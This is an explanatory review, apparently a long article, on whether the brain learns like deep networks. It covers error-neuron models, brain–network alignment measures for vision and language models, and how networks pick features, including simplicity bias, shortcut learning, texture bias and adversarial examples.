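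Max and colleagues compared this model, which has error neurons, with two earlier models that compute the error separately in the dendrites of each area, as the difference between excitation and inhibition. If the excitation is 100 and the true error is 1, inhibition that is wrong by only 2% produces a false error twice as large as the real one, and this false error carries over to the next area. Each model had to imitate a random network with the same number of areas, between two and five. The dendritic models did poorly when errors had to cross more than two areas, while the model with error neurons performed about as well as an ordinary network trained by backpropagation.

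The comparison at five areas is uninformative because the ordinary network did just as well when only its last three areas were trained. The other tasks were also small, such as balancing a pole on a cart or producing ten pictures of digits. Max and colleagues also made the feedback weights noisy copies of the forward weights to save computing time. They cite a rule that could learn such copies from noise, but their simulations assume that the weight transport problem is already solved. Their error neurons can send negative signals, although real firing rates cannot be negative, and small shifts in these neurons' baseline disrupted learning.

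The weight changes in the model sometimes differed from those of backpropagation by as much as 90 degrees, meaning they had no direction in common, yet the networks still learned well. A brain could therefore pass useful errors between areas without following backpropagation closely, which makes the general idea more plausible but also harder to test. The model still makes testable predictions. Adding noise to cells in layers 2 and 3 should disturb learning much more than adding it to layer 5, and blocking the connections from the upper layers to layer 5 should remove the local error signal.

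The mouse experiment does not yet distinguish between these models. An error signal in a layer-5 dendrite could be the remainder of a local subtraction, as Galloni and colleagues propose, or it could come from separate error neurons. Max and colleagues say that one version of their model fits the findings, but that it is unclear whether the results extend beyond this task.

### Is there still no evidence?

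In 2017, when Chollet first published his statement that there is no evidence that the brain learns by anything like the mechanism of deep learning, it was a reasonable summary. Neuroscientists had already recorded responses to unexpected stimuli, but those responses alone do not show that each neuron receives an error suited to its role. "No evidence" is now too strong, because the MIT experiment provided evidence from living animals for one important ingredient of backpropagation, a signal that differs between neurons according to their effect on the outcome.

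A narrower version of the statement still holds. None of these experiments has shown a brain computing the errors of one stage from those of the next, as backpropagation does for every layer. Francioni and colleagues leave open whether errors pass between stages or arise separately at each one. They also note that their data would fit target propagation, in which feedback carries a target for a cell's activity instead of a measure of how much the cell contributed to the error. The cortex may well use a method from the same broad family as backpropagation, but so far the evidence for passing errors back through several stages comes from simulations.

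## Do networks and brains form similar representations?

The brain could form representations similar to a network's even if it learns by a different rule, because both must process the same kinds of pictures and sentences. Researchers can test this without knowing how the brain learns. They present the same pictures or story to a network and to a person or monkey, record the activity of both, and compute a score, called neural alignment, for how well the two match.

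### Two ways to measure alignment

The more common method tests whether a layer's activations predict the brain's responses. Let x be the list of activations for one picture, and y the response of one neuron, or of one small piece of tissue in an fMRI scan, which tracks blood flow. Researchers choose weights w and an offset b so that

y ≈ w·x + b

for some of the pictures, then use the same weights to predict the responses to pictures they held back. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual responses, or the share of the variance that the prediction explains. They usually do this for many layers and report the best one.

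The other method, representational similarity analysis (RSA), compares the network with the brain without fitting any weights. Researchers compute how much the activity patterns for each pair of pictures differ, once in the network and once in the brain. The score is the correlation between the two lists of differences.

The two methods can disagree completely. Suppose a layer has two units, one with activation 10 for dogs and 0 for cars, and the other with activation 1 for large objects and 0 for small ones. A brain region has two neurons that encode the same properties, but the first responds to dogs with 1 and the second responds to large objects with 10.

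| Pair of pictures | Distance in the network | Distance in the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Large dog, small dog | 1 | 10 |
| Large car, small car | 1 | 10 |
| Large dog, large car | 10 | 1 |
| Small dog, small car | 10 | 1 |
| Large dog, small car | 10.05 | 10.05 |
| Small dog, large car | 10.05 | 10.05 |

A linear map that divides the first activation by 10 and multiplies the second by 10 predicts both neurons perfectly. But the correlation between the two columns of distances is −0.49, because the network mainly separates dogs from cars and the brain region mainly separates large from small. Linear prediction is in effect a probe for brain activity, so a high score does not show that the network uses the information or gives it the same importance as the brain does.

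The best-known benchmark for comparing networks with brains is Brain-Score, a public leaderboard for image networks. According to *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (2026), it combines tests of behaviour with scores for how well a network predicts activity in V1, V2, V4 and the inferotemporal cortex (IT). These are successive areas in the pathway the primate brain uses to recognise objects.

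### Successive layers and successive visual areas

The modern comparison began with a 2014 study by Daniel Yamins and colleagues. Its main finding, as Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) recount in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, was that units in a network optimised for recognising objects responded to images much as neurons in monkey IT do. Such a network even predicted the neurons' responses better than one trained directly to predict them. Later studies, summarised in *STSBench*, found that early layers best predict V1 and later layers best predict V4 and IT.

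Part of this order could come from the design, since later layers of a convolutional network and later visual areas both respond to larger parts of the picture. Cadena and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* by training one architecture on many different tasks. In most cases, the best layer for V4 was higher than the best layer for V1. But the same layer was best for both areas when the network had random weights or was trained to find edges, solve jigsaw puzzles or locate vanishing points. The order therefore depends on whether the network is trained and on which task.

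Training often has only a small effect on alignment scores. Saxe, Nelli and Summerfield (2020) report that the best image classifiers explained about 60% of the variance in IT responses, and that much poorer classifiers explained only 5% less. Trained networks matched human brain scans only about 5–10% better than untrained ones in most visual regions. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a network has *learned* the same features as a brain.

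### More accurate networks, worse matches

For some years, networks that classified images more accurately also tended to align better with neural responses. Linsley, Feng and Serre found that this trend has stopped. In the Brain-Score data, the best alignment with inferior temporal (IT) cortex rose with ImageNet accuracy up to about 70%, where networks explained roughly half of the variance in the neurons' responses. The best alignment was lower among networks with higher accuracy.

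They saw the same reversal when they tested hundreds of networks from a public library on recordings from monkeys that looked at different parts of natural pictures. On a carefully relabelled version of ImageNet, 111 of the networks were as accurate as people, and four were more accurate. One of those four, EVA-02 from 2023, matched IT no better than MobileNetV3 from 2019. Among the less accurate networks, those with more training data tended to match better. Among the more accurate ones, neither size nor training data nor type of architecture explained the differences.

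This may be because the newer networks rely on different parts of the picture than people do. Linsley and colleagues had built an online game in which people highlight the parts of a photograph that matter for recognising the object. They compared maps of these highlights with maps of how strongly each pixel affected a network's decision. The best network captured about half the variance in people's maps. More accurate networks matched people less well, and often relied on things like backgrounds and watermarks.

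To test this explanation, they changed the training. Their method, harmonization, adds a second goal to the usual one. In outline,

loss = classification error + λ × difference between the network's map and people's map.

Networks trained this way matched IT significantly better, even though the added goal came from people's judgments, not neural recordings. This is better evidence than a correlation across hundreds of networks that differ in many ways, and it suggests that the architecture doesn't make the decline inevitable.

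In *Alignment between Brains and AI*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared 594 vision models and found a correlation of 0.53 between ImageNet accuracy and alignment with the brains of people looking at photographs. This seems to contradict the decline, but the overall correlation can be positive even if alignment falls among the most accurate models. For example, if five networks have accuracies of 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80% and alignment scores of 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.45, the correlation is 0.92, although the most accurate network does not have the highest alignment. The two studies also used different species, recordings and measures, so they do not test quite the same thing.

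### When several models tie for best

*Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) compared 47 image and video models with fMRI scans of ten people watching more than 1,000 three-second videos. V-JEPA 2, which learns by predicting missing parts of videos, had the highest overall scores on both linear prediction and RSA. For most brain regions, however, several other models scored so close to it that the difference could have come from the choice of participants. These included CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions, and a model trained to reconstruct scenes in three dimensions. If models with such different data, training objectives and architectures score so similarly, we cannot use the score to determine which of them works most like the brain.

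Höfling and colleagues also asked how well one person's brain activity predicts another's. The best models matched or exceeded these brain-to-brain scores in almost every region when compared using linear prediction, but not when compared using RSA.

Exceeding a brain-to-brain score is easier than it sounds, because both brain recordings contain noise. Suppose two people's responses consist of the same signal plus independent noise with the same variance as the signal. Each recording then has a correlation of 0.71 with the signal, but the two recordings have a correlation of only 0.5 with each other. A noise-free model whose output has a correlation of 0.75 with the signal would have a correlation of 0.75 × 0.71 = 0.53 with either recording. It would predict each person's responses slightly better than the other person's responses do, while missing a good part of the signal they share. Averaging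 several people's recordings removes much of the noise, and when Höfling and colleagues used such an average as the predictor, the models had to meet a substantially higher standard.

They then introduced a stricter test, which uses the relations between regions. Activity in one person's V1 predicts another person's V1 well, nearby areas less well and distant ones poorly. This list of scores is the region's alignment pattern. A model that resembles V1 should produce a similar list. Here is a made-up example with three regions:

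| Predictor | Score for V1 | Score for a middle region | Score for a late region | Correlation with the brain's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another person's V1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | – |
| Model A | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Model B | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | −0.5 |

Models A and B predict V1 equally well, but model B predicts the late region even better, so its match to V1 is not specific to V1.

In the real data, the patterns were consistent from person to person and different for each region. For six regions, they also resembled the brain's physical wiring, measured in 1,065 other people. No model resembled the brains as closely as the brains resembled each other, and the V-JEPA models, which had led the ordinary ranking, did poorly for most regions. Requiring a model to do well on both tests left far fewer candidates for most regions. The test still compares only patterns of activity, so a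 model that passed could compute them differently from the brain.

### Do better language models match the brain better?

To compare language models with brains, researchers usually record people's brain activity while they listen to or read a text, and give the model the same text. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 fMRI studies, 22 of which used linear prediction. Several of the studies reported that larger models predict brain activity better, and the review concludes that alignment tends to increase with model size and performance. It also cites evidence that alignment nearly reaches its maximum after 100 million words of training, and that further gains in predicting words don't raise it.

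Shen and colleagues report the strongest relation, a correlation of 0.89 between benchmark results and brain alignment across 36 language models. The people in the scanner looked at photographs, and the models received their captions, so the result concerns how people and models represent the content of a scene, not how they process sentences.

Shen and colleagues also found that, during training, alignment rose before performance did, and suggested that brain-like representations may be "a necessary stepping stone". The order alone doesn't support this, because anything a model learns early, such as which words are related in meaning, will appear before its benchmark results improve, whether or not the improvement depends on it.

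Larger models could have higher scores for a simpler reason. They represent each word with more numbers, which gives the linear map more inputs. In one of the datasets used in *Vectors from Larger Language Models* (Lin, Zhu and Schuler, 2025), the map had only about 300 sentences per person to learn from, while the largest models supplied thousands of numbers for each sentence. Even random numbers can help if they depend on the text, because some will happen to track things like a word's position in the sentence.

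Lin, Zhu and Schuler therefore compared each Pythia model with an untrained copy of the same size:

contribution of training = score of the trained model − score of the untrained model.

Lin and colleagues used five datasets, two of brain scans and three of reading times, and took vectors from four depths in each model. Larger untrained models also predicted people's responses better, on all datasets but one. Training contributed less as models got larger, and the decrease was significant in 14 of the 20 combinations of dataset and depth. On three datasets, the contribution of training fell to zero at a few billion parameters. They checked whether the larger models had simply neared the best possible score, and found that most were far below it.

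Two other controls weaken the scaling effect without reversing it. Lin and colleagues cite a study by Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues that selected the same number of units from every model and found no trend in either direction. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) found no systematic gain from about 7 billion to about 14 billion parameters.

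Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, applied the strictest controls. A model's features had to predict brain activity better than controls that included random features that changed equally slowly over time, and the model's own features shifted so they no longer matched the words. None of the 146 final comparisons passed. The analysis used processed data from a limited number of recordings, so it cannot rule out alignment in general, but it does show that a positive score can arise from the slow rhythm of speech and brain activity alone.

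### Layer order and the timing of brain responses

A match in the order of processing would be more informative than a high score, because it would suggest that the brain and the model go through similar stages. Goldstein, Ham and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, looked for such a match in nine epilepsy patients who had electrodes on the surface of the brain for medical reasons. The patients listened to a 30-minute podcast, and the language model GPT-2 XL processed the transcript.

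1. For each word, the researchers took the activations of all 48 layers and reduced each layer's to 50 numbers, separately for each layer so as not to mix information between layers.
2. For each layer, they fitted a linear map to the brain activity at many moments, from two seconds before the word began to two seconds after.
3. They noted the moment at which each layer's prediction was best.

In Broca's area, a region important for language, deeper layers of the model matched later brain activity. For words that the model had predicted correctly, the correlation between a layer's number and the time of its best match was 0.85. It was above 0.9 in two other language areas. In the temporal pole, the first layer matched best about 100 milliseconds before the word began, and the last layer about 400 milliseconds after. There was no clear order in an area close to the auditory cortex.

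The order could simply result from GPT-2 XL predicting the next word. Its early layers might represent the previous word and its late layers the current one, which the listener hears later. To test this, Goldstein and colleagues made 10,000 sets of artificial layers by mixing the first and last layers in different proportions. The real layers matched the timing of brain activity significantly better than the artificial ones. This rules out a linear mixture of the two words, but not every nonlinear one.

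Raugel, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path*, found the same order in magnetic brain recordings from three people who each listened to ten hours of audiobooks. The order appeared in all nine models they compared first, including two that were not standard transformers, but not in untrained versions. Within the Pythia family, the correlation between depth and timing rose from 0.44 in the smallest model, which was not significant, to 0.96 in the largest. Vector size cannot easily explain this increase, since they reduced every layer to 50 numbers. The order disappeared when the models had only a single word of context.

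fMRI gives a different picture. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, analysed scans of 112 people who had listened to *The Little Prince* in Mandarin, English or French. The regions that a model predicted well hardly changed from layer to layer, so deeper layers did not correspond to higher brain areas. Fixed word vectors, which are the same in every sentence, often did as well as the language model's context-dependent ones.

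These results are compatible with an order in time. The scanner took one picture every two seconds, too slowly to detect differences of a few hundred milliseconds. Yang, He and colleagues also used mainly BERT models, which read text in both directions, and Raugel and colleagues found a much weaker order in such models. Goldstein and colleagues found a sequence within single brain areas, not a progression from one area to the next. They suggest that a language area may work more like a recurrent network, which applies the same connections repeatedly, than like a stack of separate layers. If so, the brain and the model go through similar sequences of representations but use different mechanisms.

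### Does prediction show a shared mechanism?

Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues argue in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* that a network's success in predicting brain activity does not show that it works the way the brain does. In an example they take from Guest and Martin, a digital clock perfectly predicts the time on a mechanical clock, yet the two have entirely different mechanisms.

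Bowers and colleagues also object to how benchmarks test networks. A controlled experiment changes one thing, for example by replacing photographs with line drawings to test how much recognition depends on shape. Brain-Score included data from such an experiment but averaged the results over all 17 conditions, and the experiment counted for half of the behavioural score. A network that failed completely on one condition and matched people perfectly on everything else would still score about 97%. Bowers and colleagues want networks to explain the results of controlled experiments, and they say that current networks account for almost no findings from psychology.

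One reply is that researchers can also use networks in experiments. Saxe, Nelli and Summerfield point to studies that tested a network's link to the brain causally, by using its activations to create new images. If an image designed to excite certain neurons does excite them, the match between network and brain is more than a coincidence in one set of photographs. This test is harder than a benchmark, but the digital clock would pass a similar one, since it is right at any time of day. Someone would have to open the clocks or interfere with their parts to tell them apart.

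*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) describes an intervention of this kind on the model's side, in which researchers trained language models to predict brain activity badly while still modelling the same text well. The models became worse at linguistic tasks, especially those involving meaning and syntax, and the researchers concluded that brain alignment is necessary for linguistic competence. A more cautious reading is that brain activity reflects the meaning and structure of sentences, so removing whatever predicts it also removes information the tasks require. That would show that the two systems share useful information, as the clocks do.

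Höfling and colleagues accept much of the criticism. They say that ordinary alignment scores may be enough to judge whether a model is a good tool for predicting brain activity, but not whether it describes how the brain computes. Defenders of the neuroconnectionist programme can agree, since they treat a network as a theory to test and revise. Linsley and colleagues' harmonization experiment is one such revision.

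### Why different systems might converge

Two systems with different learning rules can form similar representations if the data and the task allow few alternatives. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli studied deep linear networks, which learn the strongest correlations between inputs and targets first when their starting weights are small. These correlations are a property of the data, so two such networks should form similar representations even if their random starting weights differ. According to Saxe, Nelli and Summerfield, networks with large starting weights also learn to behave correctly, but their representations vary from network to network. Sharing data and a task therefore makes similar representations more likely only if training changes the features.

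Höfling and colleagues discuss a related argument, the contravariance principle. Fewer kinds of systems can solve a hard task than an easy one, so systems that solve hard tasks should resemble each other more. Minyoung Huh and colleagues went further in 2024. Their Platonic Representation Hypothesis is that models converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they grow and improve, whether they learn from pictures or from text. If brains represent the same reality, better models should also become more like brains.

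Alignment falls among the most accurate image networks, which is a problem for this prediction. Höfling and colleagues suggest that alignment may have risen earlier because networks learned general regularities of natural scenes, which any good visual system has to represent. Beyond these regularities, there may be several ways to recognise objects, and the newest networks may use one that the brain does not.

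It is also uncertain how far models converge with each other. One common measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), makes a table of the similarities between all pairs of inputs for each model, centres both tables, and computes the cosine similarity between them. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger and colleagues (2026) compared such scores with scores from shuffled inputs, where any similarity must be due to chance. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that this correction largely removed the rise of CKA with model size. Larger models still agreed more about which inputs are each other's nearest neighbours, but not about how far apart they are. Shen and colleagues also used CKA to measure brain alignment, so model size may have inflated some of their scores.

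Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction does not settle the matter. Researchers usually compare many pairs of layers and keep the highest score, and Shi and colleagues show that correcting this maximum can itself make the trend disappear. Models may therefore still converge in their overall geometry.

Similarity between models can also come from their design. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with random weights had representations even more similar to one another than trained models did, and attributes a substantial part of the similarity to the transformer architecture. The brain is not a transformer, so a match between it and a language model more likely comes from the structure of language, including which words occur together and which have related meanings. This would also explain why fixed word vectors,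 which involve no layered processing of the sentence, often predict brain scans as well as a language model does.

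## Which features does a network learn, and do they carry over to new data?

Two networks can fit the same training data equally well with different features, then give different answers on new data. The layered description doesn't specify which features training will produce. It also doesn't explain why those features so often work on new inputs, because a network with the same layers can also fit data with no pattern to learn.

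### Fitting labels that mean nothing

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained several networks on the CIFAR-10 photographs, then replaced every training label with a random one and trained the same networks again.

| Network | Test accuracy, real labels (%) | Training accuracy, random labels (%) | Test accuracy, random labels (%) |
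|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 85.8 | 100.0 | 9.8 |
| AlexNet (convolutional) | 76.1 | 99.8 | 9.9 |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 52.4 | 100.0 | 10.5 |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 50.5 | 99.3 | 10.6 |

All four networks fitted every training picture when the labels were real, and almost as many when the labels were random. After training on random labels, they did no better than chance on new pictures. A larger network fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels on ImageNet, with no change to its training settings. Networks could also fit random labels for pictures made of pure noise.

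Fitting arbitrary labels takes fewer weights than one might expect. Zhang and colleagues proved that a relu network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can produce any labels for n different examples with d inputs each. The construction works like this:

1. Use d weights to turn each example into a single number, chosen so that no two examples get the same one. Sort the examples by this number.
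2. Give each of n hidden units an offset, so that the first switches on just before the first example, the second between the first and second examples, and so on.
3. Set the n output weights in order. The first makes the first example correct. The second corrects the second example without affecting the first, because its unit is still off there.

For the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10, with 3,072 numbers each, this takes 103,072 weights. The small Inception network has 16 times as many.

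These networks can fit almost anything, so the classical explanation of generalisation cannot account for their success on new data. It holds that a model with a limited capacity to fit arbitrary labels can fit the training data only by finding a real pattern. The number of layers cannot be the explanation either, because it was the same in both runs. *Regularisation*, meaning measures against memorising, helped only a little. Showing the Inception network randomly cropped versions of the pictures raised its test accuracy from 85.8% to 89.3%, and weight decay alone raised it to 86.0%. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) describes the puzzle as a learning algorithm that generalises well without a simple class of models to choose from.

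The two runs differ in how the pictures relate to the labels. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted every label, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. The networks apparently learned whatever pattern was left and memorised the rest.

Training also favours some solutions over others, which is clearest in a linear model. Suppose the only training example has inputs 3 and 4 and a target of 25. Any weights with 3w₁ + 4w₂ = 25 fit it, including (−5, 10). But gradient descent starting from zero can only move the weights along the direction of the inputs, so it arrives at (3, 4), the solution with the smallest weights. In deep networks this tendency is harder to define. Researchers usually call it *simplicity bias* and test for it with data that a network can fit in more than one way.

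### An easy cue and a hard one

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built such a choice into 50,000 training pictures. The top half of each picture showed a handwritten digit and the bottom half a photograph from CIFAR-10. One class always paired a 0 with a car, and the other always paired a 1 with a truck. Either half alone was enough to classify every picture correctly.

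Replacing each half of the picture in turn with the same half of a randomly chosen picture showed which half a trained network relied on. Its accuracy fell to chance when the digit was replaced but stayed essentially the same when the vehicle was. The network had not used the vehicle, even though the vehicle alone predicted the label perfectly.

In artificial data, Shah and colleagues could define a feature's simplicity exactly, as the smallest number of straight cuts that separates the classes. If one class always has negative values of a feature and the other positive ones, one cut is enough. If the classes alternate in five bands, it takes four. They then made the one-cut feature noisy, so that it allowed at most 95% accuracy, while each of the other features still allowed 100%. The networks continued to rely only on the one-cut feature, so their bias towards simplicity reduced accuracy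 even on new data of the same kind.

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's *predictivity*, how reliably it indicates the label, from its *availability*, how easily a network can extract it. They trained ResNet-18, a convolutional network, on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours both depended on the class. When the two shapes were equally reliable, the network relied more on the larger one. When the circle was four times the size of the square, the network relied more on the circle even if the square was more reliable.

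One step of gradient descent shows why size can matter so much. Let both cues be +1 or −1, like the label, with the easy cue s right 85% of the time and the hard cue c right 90% of the time. The easy cue reaches the network four times as strongly:

output = w₁·4s + w₂·c.

Both weights start at zero, and training uses the squared loss from the earlier examples. The slope for each weight is then proportional to the average product of its input and the label, so the first step changes w₁ in proportion to 4 × 0.7 and w₂ in proportion to 0.8. Because w₁ multiplies 4s, the easy cue's contribution to the output is proportional to 4 × 4 × 0.7 = 11.2, compared with 0.8 for the hard cue. The easy cue therefore contributes 14 times as much as the hard cue, although it is less reliable.

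A linear model corrects this imbalance if it trains for long enough, because the best weighting of the two cues does not depend on their scale. Hermann and colleagues found that linear models were relatively unbiased in their experiments. Adding a single hidden layer of relu units produced a bias, and more layers made it stronger. Hermann and colleagues also derived the difference between linear and relu networks mathematically, using some approximations, for very wide networks in the lazy regime. Networks that do not learn their features can therefore also prefer available features.

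In ordinary pictures, colours and backgrounds cover many pixels, which makes them highly available. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) used red and green digits whose colour matched the class 90% of the time. The two directions of greatest variation in the raw pictures encoded mainly colour, and networks learned it early in training. Such a feature is called a shortcut because it predicts the answer in the training data but fails when conditions change.

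More data can change which feature a network uses. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, compare training with finding the shortest description of the labels:

total length = bits to describe the rule + bits to correct its mistakes.

Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and gets 90% of the labels right, while a better feature takes 5,000 bits and gets 99% right. Correcting the mistakes takes about 0.47 bits per example for the shortcut and 0.08 for the better feature. Counting both the feature and the corrections, the better feature gives a shorter total description only above about 12,600 examples. On a partly artificial benchmark, as the amount of data grew, networks switched between features in the same order as the best compressor. More data doesn't always help, though, because a complicated feature can also be unreliable,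 and a small dataset then keeps the network from learning it.

People also have a simplicity bias. In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (2026), 207 participants learned to sort eight kinds of cartoon bugs into "good" and "bad". A rule based on one feature, such as the wings, worked for six of the eight. Both the participants and small networks trained on the same sequences of bugs showed this bias.

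### Shape or texture?

The pictures of what activates each layer suggest that image networks recognise an object by assembling its shape from smaller parts. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested this by setting shape against texture. They used *style transfer*, a method that repaints one picture in the style of another, to make 1,280 images such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People and networks had to assign each image to one of 16 categories. The score counts only answers that matched one of the two cues:

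shape score = shape answers ÷ (shape answers + texture answers).

| Who classified the images | Shape score (%) |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9 |
| AlexNet | 42.9 |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1 |
| VGG-16 | 17.2 |
| ResNet-50 trained on repainted pictures | 81 |

The last row comes from a network trained on a version of ImageNet in which every photograph was repainted in the style of a random painting. Texture no longer helped, so the same architecture learned to use shape. In ordinary ImageNet, texture is nearly enough to identify the object. A network given only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, with no information about how they fit together, had the right label among its top five predictions for 70% of the photographs. For the repainted photographs, the figure fell to 10%.

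Several researchers have since disputed what the test measures. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) points out that the texture also fills the background, so these images contain more texture than shape. ResNet-50's preference for texture weakened in proportion as the background was faded to white.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, object to the score because a network that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. When convolutional networks could answer with any ImageNet class, they recognised on average 4% of the shapes and 21% of the textures. When they had to choose from a restricted list, they recognised 20% and 30%. The shape score calculated from these averages is 16% in the first case and 40% in the second, although the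 networks and images were the same.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, avoided the conflict by removing one cue at a time. They either smoothed away texture or cut the picture into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A coarse grid destroys the overall shape, and a fine grid also destroys the shapes of parts. The table shows how much of its original accuracy each observer kept.

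| Observer | Texture smoothed (%) | 3 × 3 grid shuffled (%) | 6 × 6 grid shuffled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98 | 97 | 76 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80 | 83 | 28 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87 | 94 | 62 |
| CLIP | 95 | 96 | 76 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that the older networks rely mainly on the shapes of small parts. But the fine shuffle was a stronger treatment than the smoothing. By the study's own measures, the shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape in a picture, while smoothing left about half of the texture. This may explain part of the difference.

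Results for newer models also depend on the test. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), standard image networks still classified mainly by texture when texture and shape conflicted, while networks trained with guidance from language relied more on shape. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) reports that generative models also lean more towards shape than traditional convolutional networks. CLIP, which was trained on pictures and captions, came closest to people in the suppression test. Training with language therefore seems to make networks more human-like in this respect, though these studies tested image models, not chatbots.

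The data matter at least as much. With one architecture and the same basic training, Burgert and colleagues found that networks relied most on shape for everyday photographs, more on colour for medical images, and more on texture for satellite images. A field of wheat has no characteristic outline, so it may be right to rely on texture there. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports that networks can take shortcuts even on such tasks. The networks it tested used a few coarse patterns of light and dark, although fine detail predicted the answers better.

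### Predictive but fragile features

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered slightly, often invisibly, so that a network gets it wrong. Many researchers regarded such errors as faults in the network. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that they come from real patterns in the data that people do not notice. With labels y of +1 and −1, and a feature f that assigns a number to each input x, they distinguish two properties:

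- f is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive.
- f is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an opponent may make the worst possible small change to every x.

A feature can be very useful for predicting labels without being robust to small, deliberate changes in the input. Suppose a picture consists of 3,072 numbers, and the label shifts each number by 0.01, following a fixed pattern of pluses and minuses for one class and the opposite pattern for the other. Random noise of about 0.1 in each number hides the shift from anyone looking at the picture. But adding up all the numbers with the signs of the pattern gives a signal of 30.7 for the first class and noise of only 5.5, so the sum predicts the label almost perfectly. An opponent who changes each number by 0.02 against the pattern turns 30.7 into −30.7 and reverses the answer.

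*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) describes the experiments behind the argument. In one, the researchers altered pictures so that a network assigned them to a new class, then used that class as the label. For example, a picture of a dog that the network classified as a cat would be labelled "cat", although a person would still see a dog. A new network trained only on these pictures learned to classify unaltered ones. The researchers also built a dataset that kept only robust features, and a network trained on it in the ordinary way had some resistance to attack.

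This is good evidence that fragile features can generalise, but it doesn't show that every adversarial example uses one. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* argues that some adversarial examples exploit blind spots in the weights of one particular network, and calls these "adversarial bugs". *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes that fragile features are as useful as natural image features, arguing that if they were, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone.

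Simplicity bias may be another source of fragility. If 100 features each equal 1 for one class and −1 for the other, a network that uses only one changes its answer when that feature moves by 1. A network that adds up all 100 changes its answer only when the input moves a distance of at least 10, the square root of 100. Shah and colleagues argue that this is why relying on the simplest feature leaves networks vulnerable to small changes in the input. Their account and that of Ilyas and colleagues can both be true, since a network may use fragile features and also fail to use robust ones that would have protected it.

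Which features a network learns can affect how it responds to adversarial attacks. Linsley and colleagues report that networks trained to rely on the same parts of a picture as people do also responded to these attacks in a more human-like way.

### Useful features that the output ignores

A network that relies on a shortcut may still have learned the better feature. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson showed this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) using Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and water birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. In 95% of the training pictures, the background matches the bird. An ordinary network classifies most test pictures correctly but often fails when the background doesn't match the bird.

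They trained one network with no mismatched pictures at all. In the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, it was only 38.4% accurate. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network was 94% accurate, so it could recognise the birds perfectly well. They also found that the network's score for each class was roughly the sum of a score for the bird and a score for the background. Write the two signals as +1 or −1, with

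output = bird + 2 × background.

A water bird on land gives 1 − 2 = −1, the wrong answer, although the network has identified the bird correctly. Changing the two weights in this last step is enough to correct the answer.

Their method does that. It freezes all the earlier layers, discards the last one and trains a new one on a small set in which every combination is equally common. The results for four standard tasks were:

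| Task | Shortcut | Worst group, before → after (%) | Average, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land or water bird | Background | 74.9 → 92.9 | 98.1 → 94.2 |
| Blond hair or not | Gender | 46.9 → 88.3 | 95.3 → 91.3 |
| How two sentences relate | Words such as "no" | 65.9 → 74.7 | 82.8 → 82.1 |
| Toxic comment or not | Mention of a social group | 55.6 → 70.1 | 92.1 → 87.2 |

The average falls because the shortcut really does help on data like the training set.

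The networks in the table had already trained on large general datasets, which may have supplied some of the useful features. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore trained smaller networks from scratch on pictures in two halves, like those of Shah and colleagues. When the easy digit matched the label 99% of the time, a new last layer could use the harder half almost as well as a network trained on that half alone. When the digit always matched, this still worked if the harder half showed another digit or a piece of clothing, but not as well if it showed a car or truck. The compression account would predict such a difference, since a shortcut that never fails leaves no mistakes for a second feature to correct. However, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) found that the strongest components of networks trained on digits and vehicles generally do register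 the vehicle.

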